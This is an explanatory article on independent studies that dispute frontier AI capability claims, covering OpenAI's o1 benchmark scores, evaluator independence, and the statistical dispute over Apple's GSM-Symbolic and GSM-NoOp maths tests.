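# Independent Studies That Dispute Frontier AI Capability Claims, and How They Were Received

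## What independent capability studies measure and where they can be disputed

An independent capability study tests an AI model and is run by people who do not work for the company that built it. Most of these studies test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge collections of text to predict and produce more text. Companies announce each new model with a set of test scores, and outside researchers then check whether the scores are accurate and whether they show what the company implies. Since 2024, several of these studies have found models less capable than their scores suggest. Other researchers have criticized the studies in response, mostly over their methods, including whether some test questions had an answer at all.

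### The claim: OpenAI's o1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Most of the evidence for its abilities came from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For mathematics, OpenAI used the AIME, a 15-problem exam for the strongest American high-school students. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the technical post OpenAI published that day, reports that o1 solved 74% of the 2024 problems, while the older GPT-4o solved 12%.

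The same post gives two higher scores for o1 on the same exam. The 74%, or 11.1 problems out of 15, came from one answer per problem. The score rose to 83% when OpenAI drew 64 answers to each problem and took the most common one, and to 93% when it drew 1,000 and ranked them with a separately trained scoring function. OpenAI used the 93% score for its comparison with the top 500 students in the country.

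In its product announcement for the general public, OpenAI (2024) gave the scores 83% and 13% but did not mention the 64-answer vote. Customers could not yet use the model that scored 83%. That day they got o1-preview, an earlier version that scored 45% with one answer and 57% by vote. The shading in the technical post's bar charts showed the 64-answer vote, as a caption explained. Readers commonly missed this, according to *OpenAI's o3* in Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research.

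These numbers can all be correct, since they measure different procedures. OpenAI also cautioned that, although o1 had beaten experts with doctorates on a set of hard science questions, this did not make the model more capable than such an expert in every respect.

### What a benchmark score supports

By itself, a benchmark score shows only what share of a particular set of problems a model got right under particular settings. Any broader claim needs an argument. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) split a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, and a metric. Their worked example is GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 grade-school maths word problems from 2021. Its phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, its task is answering the word problems, and its metric is an exact match with the right number. Construct validity is the degree to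 which the task and metric capture the phenomenon. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K broadly valid as a measure of grade-school maths, but found its validity less clear as a measure of logical reasoning.

Many benchmarks are easier to dispute. Of the 445 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions covered concepts whose meaning the field disputes. Only 16% reported error estimates or statistical tests for comparing results. Candidates take the AIME without calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a high score is poor evidence that a model can solve problems with large numbers.

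A model's score on one test is also a poor guide to its score on another. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI, tested o1 with the same software it had used for earlier models. The results were modest, and the organisers publicly wondered why they were so far below o1's scores on the AIME and in programming contests.

### Why outsiders repeat the tests

The most common worry is contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in a model's training data. The 2024 AIME problems, for example, were publicly available online. Contamination can inflate a score even if developers did not cheat. Even without leaked questions, researchers gradually come to favor methods that do well on popular benchmarks.

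In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by testing models on new competitions as soon as the questions were released. They also compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using human candidates' results to adjust for any change in difficulty. Many models did 10 to 20% better on the 2024 exam than expected from this comparison, and one, QwQ-32B-Preview, did about 40% better. This is strong evidence that the 2024 exam had become a poor measure of models' ability.

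The outside retest still supported OpenAI's claim. On the 2025 exam, o1 scored 81.7% at its medium setting, and GPT-4o scored 11.7%. Balunovic and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by treating each answer as a weighted coin toss, which gives a score a variance of p(1 − p)/N, where p is the share of correct answers and N is the number of answers. With four answers to each of thirty problems, N is 120, and the 95% margin for o1 is plus or minus 6.9 percentage points. This margin is somewhat too narrow for predicting scores on other exams, because four answers to one problem are less informative than answers to four different problems. The team also found that eight of the 2025 problems, mostly easy ones, had already appeared online in similar form, but concluded that this made little difference.

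Another reason to repeat a test is elicitation, which means the prompts, tools and settings a tester uses to get the best performance out of a model. Unless it stated otherwise, OpenAI ran o1 with the maximum computation allowed per answer. An outsider may choose settings so generous that ordinary users will never see the resulting score, or so restrictive that a capable model looks weak. The MathArena team checked suspiciously short answers by hand, in case the service running the model had cut them off.

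Developers also have an interest in high scores. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, said in a talk covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that companies usually "write their own tests and they grade themselves". The published record largely supports this. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models, and found that 68% were the developers' own.

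### Three senses of "independent"

An evaluator can be independent of a developer by not being employed by it, not taking its money, or having no stake in the result. People often use the word as if meeting one of these conditions meant meeting all three.

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, shows that an evaluator can be organisationally separate from an AI company without being financially independent of it. The benchmark comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that OpenAI does not employ or control. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25% on it, when earlier models had managed less than 2%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, as Fortune (2025) reported, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known either. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath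 Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50, which Epoch AI was still completing. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to make the funding public, although the contract did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. These facts don't show that the o3 score was wrong, but they do show why the absence of a shared employer is weak reassurance and why the holdout set was worth having.

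Evaluators can have a stake in the result without taking money from the developer. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, ask that evaluators start without a preferred finding. Evaluators may hold opinions about AI, provided those opinions do not fix the conclusion in advance. The paper also warns that bias can affect what experts notice even when they do not intend to mislead. By this standard, rival companies, people who sell evaluations, and professors with a long public record of calling language models overrated all have a stake.

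These studies are academic only in a loose sense. The two best known, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) and *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), came from researchers at Apple, which sells AI products. But Apple's researchers also publish in peer-reviewed venues such as ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, where *GSM-Symbolic* appeared in 2025.

Even an evaluator with no ties to a developer usually depends on that developer for access to the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes how developers decide who gets access and in what form, and how researchers who probe a model too hard risk losing that access or facing legal threats.

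### From wrong answers to "cannot reason"

Even a study that is independent in all three senses can use a poor test. If it argues from "the model failed these items" to "the model cannot reason", it relies at each step on an auxiliary assumption, which is something besides the claim itself that must be true of the test for the result to count.

In an invented example, a model scores 95% on a published set of timetable questions. A sceptical researcher writes 50 new ones, such as "Ana takes the 9.40 bus and changes at the station; when does she reach the coast?" The model gets 35 right, or 70%, and the researcher concludes that language models cannot reason about time. By the formula above, the margin on that 70% is about 13 points, so chance does not explain the 25-point drop. A critic then reads the 15 wrong answers.

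- Four of the questions have no answer, because the last connecting bus leaves before Ana arrives. The researcher had assumed sound items.
- Three of the answers are right. The model wrote "14:05" and the marking program accepted only "2.05 pm", so the assumption of fair scoring fails.
- Five answers break off halfway. The researcher had set a low output limit, a cap on the number of tokens (short words or parts of words) the model may write. With a higher cap the model gets all five right, so the elicitation was poor.

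Three real mistakes remain, and the corrected score is 43 out of 46, or 93%. The margin of error is now about 7 points, too wide to tell 93% from 95%, so showing a small weakness would require more data. The first calculation was correct, but a margin of error covers only chance, so it could not reveal any of these faults.

Even if the critic finds no flaw and the 70% stands, the conclusion still depends on how reasoning is defined. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) describes human reasoning broadly as the ability to draw conclusions and make decisions from available knowledge. A model that works out 35 new journeys correctly seems to do some of that. The paper reserves "formal reasoning" for the explicit, rule-based manipulation of symbols, and a reader using that definition may ask why a system that had the rule would fail to apply it on three journeys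 in ten. The paper also separates outright failure from performance that looks adequate but turns out to be unstable. "Cannot" is a strong word for the timetable result, which is unstable performance rather than outright failure.

Developers' claims depend on the same sort of inference. Anyone who concludes that o1 can reason because it solved certain problems is assuming that the problems were new to the model and that solving them takes reasoning.

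### What a model does and what it is able to do

Cognitive scientists have long separated performance, what someone does on a particular occasion, from competence, the underlying ability. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate the difference with two students. One passes by cheating without knowing the subject, and the other knows it but fails from nerves. They argue that researchers readily treat a language model as the first student but hardly ever as the second. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of reading every failure as a lack of ability.

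Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses better than language models did. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the models did as well as the people or better. The amount of text a model may write before answering can matter just as much, and a model that fails a problem may solve it when allowed to write more.

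This reasoning could be used to excuse any failure, since one can always imagine some condition under which a model would have succeeded. The best safeguard is Lampinen's method of changing the suspected factor, rerunning the test, and dropping the excuse if the score does not change. But experiments cannot always settle which demands of a test are separate from the ability being tested. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave models letter puzzles in a scrambled alphabet, saw performance fall, and concluded that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting letters, which models do badly without a programming tool. Whether counting is a side issue or part of solving the puzzle depends on what one takes analogy to be, so the two groups could agree on every score and still disagree about what the scores show.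 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that neither a single success nor a single failure settles whether a model has a capacity.

### The two camps

Capability sceptics think that current models' abilities are overstated or rest on something short of reasoning. Capability proponents think the abilities are real and growing fast, and that reported failures often come from problems with the test. Both views appeared within weeks of o1's release. In Understanding AI's early favourable review, *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, the writer found it surprisingly hard to invent puzzles that o1 could not solve. The Decoder's *Apple AI researchers question OpenAI's claims about o1's reasoning capabilities* covers a study by an Apple team whose leader, Mehrdad Farajtabar, found "no evidence of formal reasoning" in the models, o1 included. The AI researcher François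 Chollet welcomed the study as further evidence for a view that had been heresy in early 2023. OpenAI, by contrast, regarded o1 as the first model to count as a reasoner.

People can doubt a model's capabilities and still worry about its risks. Someone who thinks a model's reasoning is brittle may oppose using it to screen job applicants for that reason, and the Apple researchers gave AI safety as one reason for finding out what models can really do. Among proponents of the capability claims, some find the progress alarming and others welcome it.

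Governments and companies have begun to base rules on test results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of leading developers, describes safety frameworks under which developers typically assess a model's capabilities and the measures to contain its risks, bringing in outside assessors where they see fit. When a commitment takes effect only after tests show a given capability, understating that capability can leave a needed safeguard unused, while overstating it can lead to unnecessary precautions. Some places are also starting to require outside checks by law. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, will require large developers to undergo yearly independent audits of their catastrophic-risk assessments from 2028.

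## GSM-Symbolic and the dispute over changed numbers in school maths problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025), the first of the two Apple studies, tested whether language models can still solve a school maths problem after its numbers change. The researchers rewrote GSM8K questions with new names and values, and most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the new versions. They posted the paper in October 2024, a month after OpenAI announced o1. They hypothesise that current language models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead copy reasoning steps from their training data.

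Critics soon argued that most of the drops in accuracy were too small to distinguish from chance and that the new questions contained harder sums. The Apple team partly conceded the first point, and a 2026 rerun of the experiment partly supported both sides.

### One question, fifty versions

Mirzadeh and colleagues picked 100 questions at random from the GSM8K test set and turned each into a template, with blanks in place of the names and numbers. One of the questions is about a woman who gets out toys for her nephew. She has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and then buys a tube of bouncy balls that brings the total to 62. To find the number of balls, one adds the three known amounts (31 + 8 + 9 = 48) and subtracts the result from the total (62 − 48 = 14). The template allows these values:

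| Blank | Original question | Values the template allows |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Sophie | a list of names |
| Relative | nephew | nephew, cousin or brother |
| Building blocks | 31 | 5 to 100 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5 to 100 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5 to 100 |
| Total | 62 | 100 to 500 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 85 to 200 |

A program fills in the blanks at random and keeps only combinations in which the four kinds of toy add up to the total. For example, with 40 blocks, 25 animals, 60 rings and a total of 245, the answer is 120, and the steps to reach it are the same as before.

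The team filled each template 50 times to make 5,000 questions, divided into 50 sets of 100. They read ten samples from each template and reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

Each prompt began with the same eight worked examples from GSM8K, with step-by-step solutions, and ended with the new question. Of the 25 models tested, 21 were fairly small open models, which anyone can download and run. The other four were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview. The team ran nearly all the models at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next token, so chance should not affect the answers. OpenAI did not offer this setting for o1-mini and o1-preview.

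### Scores on the new questions

Of the 25 models, 22 had a lower average score on the new versions than on the 100 original questions. The table shows nine of the 25. The standard deviation (SD) measures how much a model's score varied across the 50 sets.

| Model | Originals (%) | New versions, mean % (SD) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53 | 41.4 (3.56) | −11.6 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42 | 30.5 (3.47) | −11.5 |
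| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 (2.99) | −7.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 (3.38) | −5.9 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74 | 74.6 (2.94) | +0.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95 | 91.7 (2.02) | −3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 (1.87) | −0.1 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 94.5 (1.58) | +1.5 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 (1.82) | −3.3 |

The paper also has a chart in which every model, including o1-mini, scores lower on the new versions than on the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 questions. The 100 original questions are the better baseline because the new versions are based on them.

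GPT-4o's score fell by a tenth of a point, which Mirzadeh and colleagues call negligible. That result is hard to reconcile with a general claim about language models, and most of the paper's evidence on changed numbers comes from the small open models.

To find out which change lowered scores, the team changed only the names in some versions and only the numbers in others, and reported results for six open models. Changing the names hardly hurt performance on average. Five of the six models scored slightly higher than on the originals, and the sixth lost 0.6 points. When only the numbers changed, four of the six lost between 2.7 and 5.3 points.

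Contamination would produce this pattern. A model that had memorised "14" as the answer to the toy question could still answer correctly if Sophie had a different name, but would be wrong once the numbers changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues offer contamination as one explanation for the drops. Even if they are right, contamination would not show that the models cannot reason, since a model that has seen an answer may also be able to work it out.

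Phi-3-medium's results are more puzzling. It scored 89% on the original problems, 91.8% with new names and 89.0% with new numbers, but only 82.5% with both. Harder arithmetic cannot easily explain the drop, since changing only the numbers left the score at 89.0%.

The team also varied the length of the questions. In the paper's example, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. An easier version has a single rate, while a harder one adds a third rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes, which lowers the cost to $24. The hardest version also takes 25% off any bill over $10, which lowers the cost to $18.

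Phi-3.5-mini scored 87.6% with a clause removed, 82.1% on the standard version, 64.8% with one clause added and 44.8% with two. GPT-4o fell only on the hardest version, to 88.0%, and o1-preview scored 94.0% there, slightly above its standard score. (A further test, which adds a clause with no bearing on the answer, hurt every model and led to a separate dispute.)

Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that accuracy falls at an increasing rate as clauses are added to a problem, while the number of steps rises steadily, and that this fits pattern-matching better than formal reasoning. But people also find longer problems harder, and the paper has no human results for comparison. The researchers also trained Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 questions with one extra clause. It got slightly better at those questions and worse at questions with two, and they conclude that more training data will not improve reasoning.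 One small model is weak evidence for that, especially since o1-preview had no trouble with the longer questions in the same paper.

### How much variation to expect from chance

GSM-Symbolic emphasises that scores varied at all among sets of questions that need the same steps. Gemma2-9b's best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 points apart. According to the paper, a schoolchild who understood the maths would not show this variation when only the names changed, but the team did not test any children.

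Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, replied that the score of any model that sometimes makes mistakes will vary between question sets. They used the same coin-toss formula for variance as the MathArena team, p(1 − p)/N, where p is the chance of a correct answer and N is the number of questions. For Phi-3.5-mini, p is 0.821 and N is 100, which gives a standard deviation of 3.8 points. With that standard deviation, scores on fifty sets would typically span about 17 points from worst to best. The model's actual scores had a smaller standard deviation, 3.4 points, and a smaller span, about 15 points.

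The formula also weakens an argument about the longer questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that scores varied more as clauses were added, and took this as a sign that pattern-matching was getting harder. But p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so a model whose accuracy falls from 82% to 45% will vary more whatever the reason for the fall. This may not be the full explanation, because Phi-3.5-mini's standard deviation on the hardest version was 6.3 points, and independent answers to 100 questions cannot produce a standard deviation above 5. The hardest sets may have held fewer questions, which would raise that limit.

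Ivanova and colleagues pointed out a flaw in their own statistical model. A language model nearly always answers some templates correctly and nearly always fails on others, and neither kind adds much variation. The coin-toss formula assumes there are no such differences between templates, so it overstates the noise. The critics' significance test depends on the same assumption.

### Two significance tests for Phi-3.5-mini

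Phi-3.5-mini got 88 of the 100 original questions right and averaged 82.1% on the new versions. The 5.9-point drop is statistically significant under some tests but not others.

Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test, which compares the average of a sample with a fixed number. Their sample was the 50 set scores and their fixed number was 88:

- The standard error of the average is 3.38 / √50 = 0.478 points.
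- The test statistic is t = (88 − 82.1) / 0.478 = 12.3.

Chance would almost never produce a value of 12.3, and the paper reports p < 0.001. But the calculation treats the score of 88 as exact, although it was measured on only 100 questions. By the coin-toss formula, that score has a 95% margin of error of about 6.4 points either way, which is larger than the drop.

A two-sample z-test allows for uncertainty in both scores. It pools the answers to estimate a single success rate, and then works out how far apart the two scores would fall by chance if that rate applied to both:

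- The pooled rate is (88 + 4,105) / (100 + 5,000) = 0.822.
- The standard error of the difference is √[0.822 × 0.178 × (1/100 + 1/5,000)] = 0.0386.
- The test statistic is z = 0.059 / 0.0386 = 1.53, which gives p = 0.13.

If the model were equally good at both kinds of question, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in eight, so the drop is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

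About 98% of the variance in the second calculation comes from the 100 original questions, so generating more new versions hardly changes the result. With 200 sets instead of 50, and the same averages, z would rise from 1.53 to 1.54, while the t statistic would double to about 25. The Apple team could have made t as large as they liked by generating more sets, without learning more about how well the model does on questions like the originals.

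Anthropic's *Statistical approach to model evals*, a general guide, also recommends using the standard errors of both scores when comparing two results. For o1-mini, which did better on the new versions, the one-sample test in *GSM-Symbolic* again gives a p-value below 0.001. By the same reasoning, o1-mini would be significantly better at unfamiliar numbers than at familiar ones, which is an odd result.

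Ivanova and colleagues ran Fisher's exact test on each model, which makes the same kind of comparison as the z-test without relying on a bell-curve approximation. They found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 did significantly worse on the new versions, and Llama3-8b did significantly better.

Two of these four results may come from a mistake in the Apple paper. For five pairs of models, each a base model and a version further trained to follow instructions, it lists the same average on the new questions and the same standard deviation to two decimal places. Llama3-8b and Llama3-8b-instruct, for example, both average 74.6% with a standard deviation of 2.94, although they scored 61% and 74% on the original questions. Separate runs are unlikely to match this closely five times, so the paper probably gives one model's result for both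 models in each pair. That would explain why Llama3-8b appears to gain 13.6 points from the new numbers and Gemma-7b appears to lose 24.4.

The new numbers may have had an effect even though the results for single models were not significant, and Ivanova and colleagues did not claim otherwise. They also tested the models as a group, choosing one from each of seven families because related models tend to behave alike. The decline was just significant with the largest model from each family (p = 0.047) but not with the smallest (p = 0.078). They called this weak evidence of a real drop.

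The Apple data contain better evidence than either side's tests on individual models. One can leave out the scores on the 100 original questions and compare versions that change only the names with versions that change both names and numbers. Phi-3.5-mini averaged 89.1% when only the names changed and 82.1% when the numbers changed too. Both averages cover many sets built from the same templates, and the 7-point gap is more than ten times its standard error, so new numbers did make these 100 templates harder for this model. For Llama3-8b-instruct the gap is only one point. The critics were therefore right about the test, but for some models the drop is real and needs an explanation.

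### The Apple team's reply

In a later revision of its paper, the Apple team conceded that its results would not be significant under the critics' assumptions and that it should have stated its own more clearly. But it kept the t-test, said that extensive statistical testing would contribute little to the paper's main point, and left readers to decide whose assumptions were better.

In its reply, the team attributes the disagreement to different philosophical views of reasoning. In the team's view, an ideal reasoner either understands a question and always gets it right, or doesn't and always gets it wrong. The team gives the example of a pupil who takes a test with ten primary-school questions and ten secondary-school ones, and who can do all of the first and none of the second. The pupil scores 50% every time. A coin-toss model with p = 0.5 would also predict an average of 50%, but it would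 wrongly predict that the pupil's score varies.

The team therefore compared a model's result on each original question with its results on the renamed versions. An ideal reasoner should get a question and all its renamed versions either right or wrong together. Gemma2-9b did not, and the team reports a similar pattern for the other models.

This argument about consistency is sound, and the earlier figures indicate the scale of the problem. When only the names changed, Gemma2-9b-it's score had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, so the number of correct answers in a set of 100 questions had a variance of 4. A question that the model gets right for a share p of the names adds p(1 − p), at most 0.25, to that variance. The model must therefore have answered at least 16 of the 100 questions correctly with some names and incorrectly with others. This is a real weakness because names have no bearing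 on the answer, and one can establish it without comparing averages.

It does not answer the statistical objection, however. The paper also claims that scores fall when the numbers change. This claim compares two averages, one of which comes from only 100 questions and so has sampling error, whatever view of reasoning one takes. If the team's main point is inconsistency, it did not need the t-test.

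Inconsistency is also weak evidence that models cannot reason. It shows that they do not reason perfectly, but a competent reasoner who sometimes makes mistakes would also be inconsistent. The reply acknowledges that people vary too, but gives no measurements to support the stated belief that they vary very little on such simple questions. The paper defines logical reasoning as the use of logical steps to reach a new goal, without specifying how often those steps must succeed.

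The pupil example shows the weakness in the critics' calculation, which treats all questions as equally hard for a given model. A test that gives each template its own difficulty would fix this.

### Larger numbers and harder sums

If the drop is real for some models, it may be because the new questions are harder. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the toy template could never produce the question it came from. The original question has a total of 62 and an answer of 14, but the template's totals start at 100 and its answers at 85. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that they kept the numbers close to those in GSM8K, but had to widen the ranges slightly to get enough valid combinations. They also acknowledge that the new questions have more three-digit answers and fewer short ones.

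Both sides agree that the test should not measure arithmetic. Ivanova and colleagues divide solving a word problem into two steps, turning the text into a series of operations and carrying them out, and count only the first as reasoning. The Apple team says it was interested in logic, not arithmetic skill. A drop in scores caused by harder arithmetic would therefore not support the Apple paper's conclusion.

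Ivanova and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by giving two models plain addition problems and measuring how accuracy fell as the numbers grew. They then calculated how often each model would get all three operations in the toy question right, with the Apple ranges and with smaller ranges that include the original values. For Phi-3.5-mini the estimates were 82.1% and 86.6%, a difference of 4.5 points, not far from its measured drop of 5.9. For Llama3-8b-instruct they were 98.2% and 99.0%, a difference of 0.8 points, which agrees with the Apple scores, where that model did not decline.

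The Phi estimate is probably too pessimistic, though. It implies that even with small numbers and perfect reasoning, the model would get more than 13% of such questions wrong, yet it got only 12% of the original questions wrong for all reasons combined. The estimate also comes from only one of the 100 templates.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked arithmetic more directly by extracting the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its answers. The equations were correct 98.9% of the time on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. In a problem with four equations, that difference would lower accuracy by about two points, but the model's accuracy fell by 7.9.

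Ivanova and colleagues raised the same objection to the longer questions, since more clauses mean more arithmetic and more chances for error. The Apple check is a stronger answer to the objection here. On the hardest version, 97.1% of Gemma2-9b-it's equations were correct, but its overall score was 41.8%. At that error rate, arithmetic mistakes alone would lower accuracy that far only if a solution needed about 30 equations, and the phone-call question needs about nine. Most of the loss must come from setting up the wrong calculation. So small models do have trouble organising longer problems, but that falls well short of being unable to reason.

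### The 2026 rerun

In 2026 another group of researchers ran 20 of the 21 open models again, with an analysis that addresses both disputes. They used a mixed model, a form of regression that gives every template its own difficulty:

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + bV + u

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, u is how easy the template is for the model, and b, the quantity of interest, is the effect of changing the question. The regression compares versions of the same template, so differences between easy and hard templates no longer count as noise. This addresses the Apple team's complaint about treating every question as equally likely to be answered correctly, and allows for the small number of original questions, as the critics wanted.

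The effect was significant at the 0.05 level for 8 of the 20 models, all of which did worse on the new versions. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 tests. One of the eight, Phi-3.5-mini, scored 87% on the originals and averaged 79.4% on the new versions. Its drop was significant only when the analysis allowed for the templates, with p = 0.013 in the mixed model and 0.06 in the pooled z-test. After a correction for the number of tests, only Phi-2's drop of 20 points remained significant.

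This is less than the Apple paper claimed but more than its critics had found. The rerun also supports the suspicion about the duplicated scores. Gemma-7b lost 0.3 points, compared with 24.4 in the Apple paper, and Llama3-8b lost 7.6 points, whereas the Apple paper reported a gain of 13.6. Other scores also differed, by up to 22 points on the original problems, perhaps because developers had updated their models or the prompts differed slightly. Conclusions about any single model are therefore shaky.

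The critics were right about the size of the numbers. The researchers collected the whole numbers in the original questions and the new versions, then compared the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gap was 0.12, meaning that at some value, the share of numbers at or below it was 12 percentage points higher in the originals than in the new versions. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

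The researchers then added a measure of number size to the regression for the eight affected models. The effect was no longer significant for Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-2b, Gemma-7b-it and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1. It persisted for Phi-2, Gemma2-9b, Mathstral-7b and Llama3-8b, though again only Phi-2's remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

An effect can remain after it loses statistical significance. Gemma-2b's odds of a correct answer on a new version were 0.42 times its odds on an original before the adjustment, and the ratio rose only slightly, to 0.49, afterwards. For Phi-3.5-mini the ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.59, so larger numbers may account for about half of its drop.

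In the most informative part of the rerun, the researchers gave the eight models the same questions with four other styles of worked example. In two of these styles, the model wrote a short program instead of a written solution, so it had to set up the calculation but a computer did the arithmetic. In one of the programming formats, Phi-2, the model with by far the largest drop, scored 63% on the originals and 66.6% on the new versions. In the other, it showed no significant drop. Phi-2 could evidently still work out which operations a new question needed but had been getting the arithmetic wrong, so by the standard both sides accept, the clearest drop in the dispute was not a failure of reasoning.

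Gemma2-9b and Mathstral-7b are better evidence for the Apple team. Larger numbers did not explain their losses in accuracy with the original prompt, and the only explanation the researchers could find was that these models were repeating patterns from their training data. But neither model had a significant loss in any of the other four formats, so the weakness seems to depend on how the problem is presented.

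The researchers left the four OpenAI models out of the rerun because of cost and practicality, so the only evidence in this dispute on how changed numbers affect those models is still the Apple team's. In that data, GPT-4o's score stays the same and o1-mini's goes up. GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview each lose 3.3 points, which is too small a drop to distinguish from chance using the critics' test.

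## GSM-NoOp and the dispute over irrelevant clauses

GSM-NoOp, the best-known test in the GSM-Symbolic paper, takes maths problems and adds a clause that should not change the answer. The name comes from "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing. All 25 models scored lower with the extra clause, and most lost more than half their accuracy.

Sceptics took this as the paper's strongest evidence. In *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the result "particularly damning" and compared it to a 2017 study in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang of Stanford used distracting material to make question-answering systems fail. The Los Angeles Times column *These Apple researchers just proved that AI bots can't think* (2024) welcomed the research as a corrective to AI companies' sales pitches. It quoted Farajtabar, who led the Apple team and did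 not expect more data, bigger models or more computing power to solve the problem.

Critics accept that the models' scores fell, but question whether the added clauses were irrelevant or whether a sensible reader might think they change the answer.

### Kiwis, inflation and donated bread

In the paper's main example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count, so the correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis without giving a reason and answered 185.

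In another question, Liam buys 24 erasers that now cost $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper at $19. The task is to work out how much he should pay now, assuming that prices were 10% lower last year because of inflation. The current prices add up to $162 + $110 + $19 = $291. OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off each price and answered $261.90, which is what Liam would have paid a year earlier.

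In the third example, a shopper buys 10 loaves at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each. The question asked is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. Mirzadeh and colleagues regard the donation as irrelevant, so their answer is $90 − $30 = $60. Both o1 models subtracted the donated items first and answered $63 − $24 = $39.

### How far scores fell

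The team added the clauses to the same templates it had used to change names and numbers. The table compares scores on the new questions with scores on the full GSM8K test set and on questions with only the names and numbers changed.

| Model | Full GSM8K (%) | Changed names and numbers (%) | With added clause (%) | Drop from full GSM8K (points) | Drop from changed questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
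| Phi-3-mini | 83.7 | 80.7 | 18.0 | 65.7 | 62.7 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 85.3 | 79.1 | 22.3 | 63.0 | 56.8 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 76.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 | 57.4 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.2 | 91.7 | 54.1 | 40.1 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.2 | 94.9 | 63.1 | 32.1 | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 95.1 | 94.5 | 66.0 | 29.1 | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 94.9 | 92.7 | 77.4 | 17.5 | 15.3 |

The paper's abstract reports a drop of "up to 65%", which is Phi-3-mini's fall of 65.7 percentage points from its score on full GSM8K. Futurism's *Fake It Till You Make It* used the same baseline for its range of 17.5 to 65.7 percent. The changed questions are a better baseline because they differ from the NoOp questions only in the added clause. Using them makes little difference for Phi-3-mini but reduces Phi-2's drop from 44.8 points to 30.2.

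These drops are too large to be due to chance, unlike most of those from changed numbers alone. Even if each of the 100 templates counts as a single answer, o1-preview's drop of 15.3 points is about three times its standard error, and GPT-4o's is about six times. The extra length of the questions does not explain the drops well either, because both models did much better on the team's longest questions, which had two extra clauses that did affect the answer.

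Mirzadeh and colleagues also remark that newer models declined more than older ones. This is partly because the older models started with lower scores. Gemma-2b fell by only 3.5 points, but it had scored just 8.2% before the irrelevant clause was added. The strongest model in the table, o1-preview, lost the smallest share of its score.

### Worked examples in the prompt

Earlier research had suggested that a better prompt might fix the problem. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant facts to school maths problems, and accuracy fell sharply. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information helped, as did generating several solutions and taking the most common answer.

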